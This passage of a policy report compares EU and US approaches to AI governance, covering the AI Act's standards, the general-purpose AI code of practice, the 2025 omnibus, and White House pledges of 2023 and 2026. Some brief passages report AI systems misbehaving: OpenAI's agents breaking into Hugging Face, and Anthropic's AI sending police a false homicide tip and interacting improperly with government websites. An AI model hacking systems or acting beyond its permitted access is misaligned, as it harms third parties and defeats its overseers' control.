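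The Observatory asked the European Commission whether such a process was sufficiently democratic, given that it had no public minutes and bound participants to confidentiality. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle of standard-setting and part of a mandatory code of conduct. The Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry.

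According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), any interested party in a participating country can comment on a draft standard during a public enquiry. This is the one opportunity outsiders have to intervene, but the committee must deal with the comments within strict time limits, and critics have to understand a technical draft well enough to propose different wording.

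The arrangement is a form of co-regulation, which a 2003 agreement between the EU institutions ruled out where fundamental rights were at stake. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said the AI Act was the first law to use standards to implement requirements on fundamental rights. Engineers can usually agree on how to measure the strength of a cable or the temperature of a battery, but how much unequal treatment a society should tolerate is a political question. The people who bear the consequences are largely absent from the committee.

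### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025 their developers have had to provide technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice.

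Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment. The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025. The Commission offered model developers and member states dedicated workshops (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), and the drafters planned others for civil society and for companies that build on the models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* criticised industry's access. Developers had a good claim to be consulted because they had to follow the code, but the access also gave them more chances to weaken it.

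The main dispute over rights concerned the list of risks that developers had to assess. The first draft named six, including large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights were in a separate category that developers could choose to consider. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* notes that the drafters had changed this category's label from "additional" to "optional".

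The drafters accepted that these risks were serious but thought that other rules, including data protection law and the Act's provisions on high-risk systems, dealt with them better. This reasoning is partly persuasive, because a model can lead to a job applicant's rejection only once an employer uses it for recruitment, and the employer's choices may matter more than the model.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) answered that existing laws do not cover the risks that arise in the model itself. It cited research finding that larger models understood an American dialect better but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers. An employer who builds on such a model cannot easily detect or correct that prejudice, but the developer can at least test for it before hundreds of companies adopt the model.

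In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), other groups objected that the third draft also made it voluntary to address child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. In July 2026, little more than a year after that draft, the EU added AI systems that generate such material to its list of prohibited practices, citing the spread of "nudification" applications. The ban applies to finished systems rather than models.

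The final code requires developers of the most powerful models to consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks. But only four risks always require a full assessment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must fully assess discrimination only if they conclude that it is a systemic risk of the model. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that the final version had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, while developers had obtained "important concessions". In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS called the final version more balanced than the drafts but still thought that it put private interests ahead of civil society's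 requests.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta must still comply with the Act after refusing to sign the code, whereas a company that leaves the Global Network Initiative is no longer subject to its assessments. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show the Commission that they comply by other means. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

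### What the digital omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several EU laws. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the AI amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI were due to begin. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the parts of the Act that it left unchanged produce this timetable:

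| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| Complaints and the right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
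| Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, including impact assessments | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

Legislators justified the delay by pointing out that the standards were late and that many member states had not set up their authorities in time. Companies would have faced higher costs without knowing how to comply. They also said that the changes did not reduce the protection of fundamental rights.

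In an open letter in November 2025, more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions had opposed the wider package, which also affected data protection. They called it the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in the EU's history. Critics of the AI changes objected that people would have to wait longer for protection from systems already in use, and that companies would benefit from the delay.

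The practical argument for postponement is partly reasonable, because a duty does little for anyone if no authority exists to enforce it. But companies did not need the standards to comply, since using them is voluntary. By treating the missing standards as a reason to delay the law, legislators let a private committee's timetable influence when the public would receive its rights. There is no evidence that companies slowed the committee down on purpose.

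For some systems, the delay may be permanent. The duties will not apply to a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date unless its developer later significantly changes its design. This exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

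The omnibus changed some of the safeguards as well. Organisations can reuse parts of their data protection assessments in the fundamental rights impact assessment. Equality bodies and similar authorities can now obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, though they keep any power under other laws to ask a company directly. The Commission had proposed to end the registration requirement for developers who decide that their system is not high-risk even though it is used in a high-risk field. Legislators kept the requirement but removed the summary of the developer's reasons from the public database. Campaigners therefore cannot read there why a company exempted itself, although authorities can still demand the full assessment.

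The omnibus also strengthened the Act. Besides adding the two new bans, it gave the Commission's AI Office the power to inspect premises, demand documents and impose fines for certain systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can act on an individual's complaint. The ban on intimate images also has a workable test for developers who did not intend their system to produce them. These developers break the law if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and they have not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them.

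### A rejected job applicant in December 2026

Suppose recruitment software rejects a woman in France and she suspects discrimination. She can already complain under Article 85 of the AI Act. But the developer's duty to examine its data for bias does not yet apply, so she may have no breach of the Act to report.

Her right to an explanation formally took effect in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027. She probably cannot use the right before then. Even after that, the employer could argue that its software was on the market before the deadline and has not changed significantly. The employer's duty to tell her that it used a high-risk system also starts in December 2027, so until then she may not know that it used one.

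Older laws offer her more. If the software made the decision without meaningful human involvement, data protection law entitles her to an explanation of how it used her data, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in February 2025. She can also sue the employer for compensation under equality law. Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. Those facts may be hard to find, because the same court held in 2012 that EU equality law does not entitle a rejected applicant to know whether the employer hired someone else, although a court may take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information.

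## Company pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's AI Act. Instead, two presidents have obtained voluntary pledges from AI companies. In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, which 16 companies eventually signed. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a shorter document about their most advanced models. President Donald Trump called the document "morally binding".

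Five of those six had also signed in 2023, so the earlier pledge gives some idea of what to expect from the later one. Researchers compared the 2023 commitments with what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and found evidence for only about half of what the average company had promised.

### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, after announcing its own AI product. All of them made essentially the same promises, in a document of three pages:

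1. to test models by red-teaming, in which insiders and outside experts deliberately try to make a system cause harm
2. to share information about risks with governments and other companies
3. to protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers that store what a model has learned and would let a thief run it
4. to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
5. to develop watermarks or other signs that AI has produced a recording or image
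6. to report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
7. to prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy
8. to develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The July version applied to generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. In September the White House changed the comparison to each signatory's own most advanced model. Both versions covered only future models, so if an employer had used software built on GPT-4 to reject applicants, the pledge would not have required anyone to test that software for bias.

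The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed any such law. President Biden issued an executive order with some mandatory requirements, but President Trump revoked it. The voluntary commitments outlasted the order, but they put little burden on the companies because nobody was responsible for checking compliance. The Biden administration had promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it created no monitoring system. Only the sixth commitment required the companies to publish anything.

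### How to score a promise

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive assessment of whether the companies kept their pledges. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge, and applies them to all 16 companies.

In the heading of the seventh commitment, for example, the companies promise research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". In the text under it, they "commit generally" to several broad aims. The researchers took four questions from these aims: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, which deal with misuse of its products, whether it advances research on AI safety, whether it advances privacy, and whether it protects children.

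Even these questions needed interpretation. To earn the point for trust and safety, a company had to identify a team responsible for it and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so, and both had made the team's assessments part of their pre-launch process.

The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical reports and policies. They left out leaks and press reports. A search tool helped them find documents they had missed. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the pledge's wording sometimes left it unclear what the companies had promised.

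### Which promises the companies kept

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months before it.

Companies did best on watermarking, with an average of 92%. This average is inflated because companies that made no audio or visual models received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but the pledge probably had little to do with this, since companies also report capabilities to advertise their models.

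The companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, because one of its tables shows full marks for Palantir where the text gives it none. Companies may have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, but others could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points.

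The average score for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for these low scores, because a reward can attract reports only if people know about it. Salesforce said that its existing reward programme met this commitment, but the researchers gave it no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

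Meta similarly claimed to have shared information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting, because they took the information-sharing commitment to mean sharing non-public information. Both companies had judged their own performance, which the wording of the commitments left them room to do.

### Privacy, children and discrimination

The results on fundamental rights look better at first than those on security. The points for advancing privacy and for protecting children each went to at least ten of the 16 companies. Anthropic, which came second overall, did not earn the privacy point.

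However, companies had to do very little to earn these points. Wang and colleagues themselves ask what would count as satisfactory progress on privacy or protecting children, and they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct pointed in the opposite direction. Meta received the point for children because it worked with two child protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The researchers noted, however, that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Encryption also protects users' privacy, so two of the promised aims conflict here, and the pledge contained no guidance on how a company should choose between them.

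Discrimination has no indicator of its own. It appears in the heading of the seventh commitment but not in the aims listed under that heading, and elsewhere only as an example of a societal risk. Seven companies earned the point for reporting on such risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger listed in the pledge, including bias, biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. A company that tested thoroughly for bias but not for self-copying would have failed the red-teaming indicator, so some of the other 14 may have tested for bias.

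None of the 30 indicators measures whether a person harmed by a system can complain or have a decision corrected. The researchers had no reason to include such an indicator, because the companies had not promised either option.

### What the scores leave open

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise without publishing evidence, which seven of the eight commitments did not require it to do. In some cases, it may have lacked permission to disclose what it had shared with a government or another company. The scores therefore measure visible compliance, which matters because outsiders cannot rely on conduct they have no evidence of.

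A journalist who questioned the companies directly reached a similar conclusion. On the pledge's first anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting.

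A high score does not prove that the pledge changed anything either. The companies were not scored on these indicators before the pledge, and some may have signed because the text described what they already did or planned to do. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September, and the researchers think the earlier group's business practices probably fitted the commitments better from the start.

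Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on the safety of the most advanced AI, was an even better predictor of a high score. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%.

Supporters of self-regulation could see this as evidence that companies improve when they work together. The Forum has published technical reports meant partly to help members keep voluntary commitments. Membership also earned companies a point directly, because one of the 30 indicators was whether they belonged to a forum that shared information about risks. But that indicator accounts for only about three percentage points of a gap of more than 30.

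The more obvious explanation for the members' high scores is that they are rich companies with advanced models, large safety teams and much public attention. They would probably have scored well without the Forum. Researchers also cannot separate the effect of membership from that of signing early, because all six members were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, which suggests that signing early did not by itself raise scores much. To learn whether the Forum helped, researchers would need to know how its members behaved before they joined.

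The Forum also has no rights groups or academics as members, unlike the Partnership on AI and the Global Network Initiative (GNI). If its members agree on a narrow reading of a commitment, nobody inside the organisation has a reason to object.

Wang and colleagues draw three lessons for later pledges. A commitment should specify its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. It should fit the company's role, because asking a company that hardly develops models to guard their weights makes little sense. The public should also be able to verify it, for example through a report six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments. They also note that a 2024 White House pledge on sexual images made or shared without consent gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because their platforms differ.

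### The "morally binding" accord of 2026

The companies that met President Trump on 29 September 2026 were under more pressure than those that had signed pledges in 2023. OpenAI's AI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some AI developers were calling for slower progress. On the day of the meeting, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the hack and that the company had ignored them.

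Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Of the six, only xAI had not signed the 2023 pledge. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft signed the 2023 pledge but are not among the six.

The accord has four points. Each company is to adopt internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, meaning it behaves as its developers intend. Staff who oversee the model must have enough power to stop it from hacking into other systems. Outside auditors are to assess the company, and an independent committee of its board is to review internal progress reports on the controls.

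These points respond closely to the Hugging Face hack and are much narrower than the 2023 commitments, which at least mentioned discrimination, privacy and children. Duball describes no provision on any of these subjects, and none that would let an affected person complain. The progress reports go to the board committee, and he mentions no duty to publish them.

The White House also announced no means of enforcement. "They're going to police themselves," Trump told reporters. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* confirms that the accord is not legally enforceable but says it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law or regulation. The headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* includes a comparison of the agreement to a constitution. This overstates the agreement's force, since a constitution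 normally gives courts or other institutions some power over those who break it.

Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could act against people who misused AI. As Duball points out, he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. That agency enforces consumer law, so it would be the natural one to give a voluntary pledge some legal force.

### From self-policing to the December deadlines

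The government remained somewhat involved. Within days, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October.

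On 20 October 2026, VandeHei and Allen wrote in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the leading AI companies were creating "a national self-governing structure". Their column describes several separate plans rather than a single organisation. Under the framework Trump had approved, the six signatories would regulate themselves, and potentially one another, without formal government monitoring.

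The column also covers plans to share the industry's wealth. Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a fund for the public benefit, and Musk promised every American child a share in his company SpaceX. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested giving the US government a 5% stake. Such gifts could help many people, including some who lose their jobs to AI, but under the UN Guiding Principles they would not make up for a failure to respect human rights.

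In an early test of self-regulation, the same column reports, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. The White House responded by telling AI companies to disclose security incidents and repair any damage, and its task force warned that this was "not optional". The government was therefore describing part of a voluntary system as compulsory three weeks after approving it, though VandeHei and Allen do not identify a law requiring companies to comply.

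The accord originally contained no dates. On 3 December the White House published a timetable it had agreed with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out this timetable.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
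| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The timetable improves on the 2023 pledges, which let a company "advance privacy" at any time and in any way. By early January, outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor and published a plan. But most of the deadlines are for preparations. A company could meet the first audit deadline by signing a contract, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The commitments are also still voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline will face embarrassment and perhaps White House disapproval.

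### The argument over self-policing

Officials presented the accord as a better way of dealing with a fast-moving technology. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that technological advances had made the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". His remarks are a fair warning about writing technical details into a statute, but a less convincing reason to have no statute, because legislators can set a general duty and leave the details to a regulator.

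Trump also argued that AI models were very complex and that it was "very hard" for someone from outside to get into them. If so, it will also be hard for the auditors on whom the accord depends.

Company leaders emphasised that they were acting together. Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start" and said it would not be the only thing the companies did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious, calling the risks "very real" and saying that ways to deal with them were still under discussion.

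Some independent commentators also saw merit in the agreement. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but his title, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), goes on to say that questions remain unanswered. Wang and colleagues, who found so many gaps in the 2023 pledge, accept that voluntary measures have advantages because they let companies try different methods, concentrate on something other than their legal risk, and use the same approach in countries with different laws.

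They also warn that a public promise can create the impression that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing, a danger that applies to both pledges. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms of the 2026 accord as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, rejected this approach before the companies signed. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution, he emphasised the need to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. After the signing, Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce harm was through "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between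 developers. He said the American people bear the costs of that race.

The companies' statements to investors lend some support to Pascal's point about liability. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots and acknowledged that it was unclear which laws might apply. A company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to prevent it, but that incentive may be weaker when liability is uncertain, and a person with a small claim may never sue.

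Desai (2026) raises a more practical objection to the audits in *Schellman CEO*, asking "Who audits the AI auditors?" The article calls this a giant loophole in the deal. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors. Still, the question is a good one, since even GNI's accredited assessors, like many factory auditors, depend on fees from the companies they inspect. An AI company that can choose any auditor, set the audit's scope and keep the report private would have even more influence over the result.

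### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Competition creates a further problem, as Anthropic's history illustrates. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. It did not ask competitors to do the same. Anthropic withdrew this unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

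The argument is plausible. A pause by one company would not remove the danger if several others were about to build similar models, and the company would lose influence over how those models were used. The argument is also convenient for a business that needs new products to raise money. The company decided alone that its promise no longer applied, as Google did when it removed its list of excluded applications.

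If Anthropic is right, voluntary promises are least reliable when keeping them would most disadvantage a company, because that is when a competitor gains most by not making them. A joint pledge reduces this problem only if every serious competitor signs and trusts the others to comply. The 2026 accord includes six American companies and has no penalty for cheating. A law would work better within one country, though it would not stop developers elsewhere. Amodei has since called for both national rules and international coordination on the pace of development.

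### What five developers ask of government

Most large developers now say they want some form of public governance, but they disagree about how much power it should have. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five of them. Microsoft's statement dates from 2023, so the company's position may have changed.

| Company | Control over the release of models | Outside checks |
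|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block those that pose a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random |
| Microsoft | A new regulator would license powerful models and the data centres that train them | Testing as part of the licence |
| OpenAI | An existing federal centre would test models, but OpenAI does not say whether it could stop a release | Independent audits required by state laws |
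| Google | Developers would certify their own models to a body that the industry funds and the government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Meta | No review before release, but the government would get access to partly trained models | No mention of external audits |

Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random addresses the weakness that Desai identified, because assessors could not win work by being lenient. Google's first audits would be closer to GNI's, which examine whether a company follows its procedures, so a company with a poor procedure could pass. If Congress set up Google's proposed body by law and defined its duties, the result would be co-regulation, but developers would still certify themselves.

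Meta argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. Its policy statement contains nothing on external audits, but Meta has agreed under the accord to hire an auditor by the end of December. It may have agreed to this only because of the accord. If the audit takes place, it would be modest evidence that a pledge can change a company's conduct.

These differences make it hard to treat calls for regulation as mere ethics washing. A regulator with the powers Anthropic proposes could stop a profitable product, including one of Anthropic's own. However, large companies may welcome rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet, and a company can safely support a law that it does not expect Congress to pass. President Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

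The more important limitation for fundamental rights is that the proposals deal mainly with catastrophic risks, model testing and relations between federal and state governments. OpenAI and Anthropic would both require whistleblower protection throughout the industry, which could help expose discrimination as well as security failures. But Pielemeier and colleagues list no request from any of the five for a right to compensation when AI harms someone. They conclude that the most urgent need is for governance grounded in human rights, with responsibility and liability clearly allocated.

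### The five questions for both pledges

The White House and the companies agreed on both pledges without giving rights groups the vote they have at GNI. In practice, the companies have even more control over the 2026 standard, because each is to write its own "minimum internal standards" by January. The government can press for better ones through its task force, but the task force's leader also runs the intelligence services and may notice a threat to national security sooner than unfair treatment of job applicants.

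Much of the 2023 pledge was too vague for anyone to prove that a company had broken it. The 2026 timetable is more precise about what a company must set up, but not about how safe its models must be. A company could meet all five deadlines and then release a model that its auditor considers dangerous.

Nobody officially checked whether companies kept their 2023 commitments, and Wang and colleagues had to work from public documents. The accord's main advantage over the earlier pledge is that it introduces auditors and board committees, who may be able to see internal records. The size of that advantage will depend on what access the auditors receive and whether anyone outside the company can read their findings.

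Apple faced no consequence under the 2023 pledge for scoring 13%. Breaking the 2026 accord carries no announced penalty either, although these companies have reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. That pressure can work, but it depends on what the president wants at the time. By contrast, a developer that signs the EU's code of practice remains subject to the AI Act and its fines whether or not it follows the code.

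Neither pledge offers an injured person a procedure for obtaining a remedy. The task force's demand that companies remedy the harm from security incidents comes closest. If the false tip from Anthropic's AI had named a man and the Philadelphia police had arrested him, the company might have apologised, corrected the record and paid him something to satisfy the White House, but he would have had no right under the accord to insist on it. A job applicant rejected by discriminatory recruitment software would be even worse off, because such discrimination is not normally a security incident.

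People affected by the hack that led to the accord are already relying on rules other than the accord. Plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action allege that OpenAI violated a California computer fraud statute, Wired reports. They argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying that its AI acted autonomously.

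## Arguments over replacing binding obligations with voluntary bodies

Officials, researchers and campaigners disagree about whether voluntary bodies can replace binding obligations. Some think they can, at least while AI is changing quickly. Others see them only as a supplement to law, and a third group thinks they do harm by delaying legislation. A person may reasonably hold different views about different risks, since an arrangement that helps prevent cyberattacks may do nothing for a rejected job applicant.

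### The case that voluntary bodies can be enough

The Trump administration holds this view, and Meta comes close to it in opposing any government review of models before their release. *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Su, 2022) describes the usual reasoning, which is that law adapts slowly and tends to stifle innovation, so the industry is better placed to write standards that protect the public. The argument also depends on companies keeping to their standards even when this costs them money, a premise its supporters rarely defend at length.

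The point about speed applies much more to technical details than to general duties. Congress passed the Age Discrimination in Employment Act in 1967, and a federal court is now considering how it applies to recruitment software. Legislators can make a standard binding and still let companies, which know their own systems best, choose how to meet it.

Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, oppose self-regulation for AI but acknowledge that it has worked in the US nuclear industry. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and presses weak performers to improve. The operators formed a "community of shared fate" because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. They also faced a public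 regulator that could close a plant, so their success does not show that an industry can do without law.

A failure by one developer of the most advanced AI may also hurt the others. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other companies also faced pressure for controls, and five of them signed the White House accord alongside OpenAI. Companies have much less reason to police one another for discrimination. If one vendor's software wrongly rejects older applicants, its competitors lose nothing and may gain its customers.

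Yeung and colleagues think it is naive to trust technology companies with voluntary standards, because the first company to attract a large number of users often gains a lasting advantage. A company that delays a launch to test for bias may lose the market to one that does not. Google and Anthropic both made promises that they later withdrew, which fits this prediction.

Not all companies prefer voluntary rules. The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table*, published in September 2026, draws on a survey of 32 private-sector actors. The largest group thought stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for both their own organisations and the public. The sample is too small to represent business as a whole, but a company that already spends money on safeguards has a reason to want its competitors to do the same.

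### Voluntary work as a supplement to law

Many defenders of voluntary bodies claim only that these bodies supplement government. Bennett Freeman, who co-founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI), describes them this way, and Chatham House takes a similar view of ethics. Su thinks company ethics and human rights law can reinforce each other. One example is Cisco, a maker of network equipment, which has linked the effects of AI to specific provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and set out what it is doing about the risks.

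Voluntary bodies can act before a legislature does and ask for more than the law requires. According to GNI, they also make later laws easier to comply with. They can be especially useful when the government itself threatens people's rights. Telenor's customers in Myanmar could not have relied on a statute written by the junta to protect them, but a company that follows GNI's principles should at least interpret such a government's demands narrowly.

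However, a voluntary body can supplement binding law only where such law exists. A company in the EU that joins one still has to obey equality and data protection law. In a country without such laws, or without courts that enforce them, the same body may be the only protection available, even if its founders meant it as a supplement. MSI Integrity's proposal that governments treat a voluntary initiative as a sign of a gap in the law would address this problem only if governments then filled the gap.

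### The case that voluntary bodies do harm

Hagendorff and Ochigame argue that voluntary ethics helps companies avoid regulation. Paul Nemitz, a European Commission adviser, agrees. Yeung and colleagues quote him as calling the growth of ethics initiatives a "genius move" by the industry. In his view, it let companies direct attention and resources towards ethics and so delay work on the law. Yeung and colleagues themselves consider the voluntary codes little more than marketing.

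The argument depends on three claims: that companies would rather avoid binding rules, that their voluntary commitments reassure legislators or take up campaigners' time, and that legislators would otherwise have acted sooner. There is good evidence for the first claim, although some companies ask for regulation. The second is plausible, since rights groups have few staff, and Access Now left the Partnership on AI to focus on campaigning for bans.

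The third claim is the hardest to establish. Congress has passed no law to replace the 2023 pledges, but it has also failed to pass a general privacy law despite years of debate, so the pledges may have made little difference.

Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024) calls the early ethics guidelines "toothless" and argues that policymakers are also distracted by speculative dangers from advanced AI, which it dismisses as "science fiction risks that will never materialize". The attack on Hugging Face has made that prediction look much too confident. The concern about distraction is more persuasive, because the accord that followed the attack has no known provision on discrimination.

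Access Now wants companies to follow the UN Guiding Principles, which are largely voluntary, but it objects to governments treating such commitments as sufficient.

### A framework based on human rights

Yeung and colleagues offer the fullest proposal for replacing self-regulation. They call it "human rights-centred design, deliberation and oversight". It begins from the complaint that "AI ethics" is an empty vessel, which companies can fill with whatever content they prefer. They see four advantages in using human rights instead:

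- Human rights supply a minimum standard that many countries already recognise.
- They belong to a wider commitment to democracy and the rule of law, whereas most ethics codes have no stated political basis.
- Lawyers have an established method for deciding when one right, or an important public interest, may limit another.
- Courts and other institutions investigate complaints, and their decisions show what a right requires in practice.

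The framework turns these rights into legal duties for developers, organised under four principles. Suppose a company is developing software to rank job applicants.

The principle of *design and deliberation* requires the company to consider human rights before it settles the design. If the software poses a high risk to those rights, the company must also consult the people it may affect, such as older and disabled applicants. If the risk is too great, the company must redesign the product or change its business model.

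*Assessment, testing and evaluation* continue from the first proposal until the software is in use. If, for example, the company found that its training data led the software to give older people lower scores, it would have to reduce this effect until the software met the legal tests of necessity and proportionality, or abandon the product in that form. After launch, it would have to record harmful incidents, including complaints from applicants, review the software in response, and publicly register any changes.

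*Independent oversight, investigation and sanction* require a public authority with enough money, expertise and legal power. The company must show this authority that its software complies with human rights. Yeung and colleagues borrow the idea from the "safety case", a system used in offshore oil drilling, which has five main features:

1. The operator identifies every major hazard and plans how to control it.
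2. The operator has to convince the regulator that its reasoning and evidence are sound, and the regulator can reject the case.
3. A competent, independent regulator checks whether the controls actually work.
4. Employees help to prepare the safety case, and inspectors consult them.
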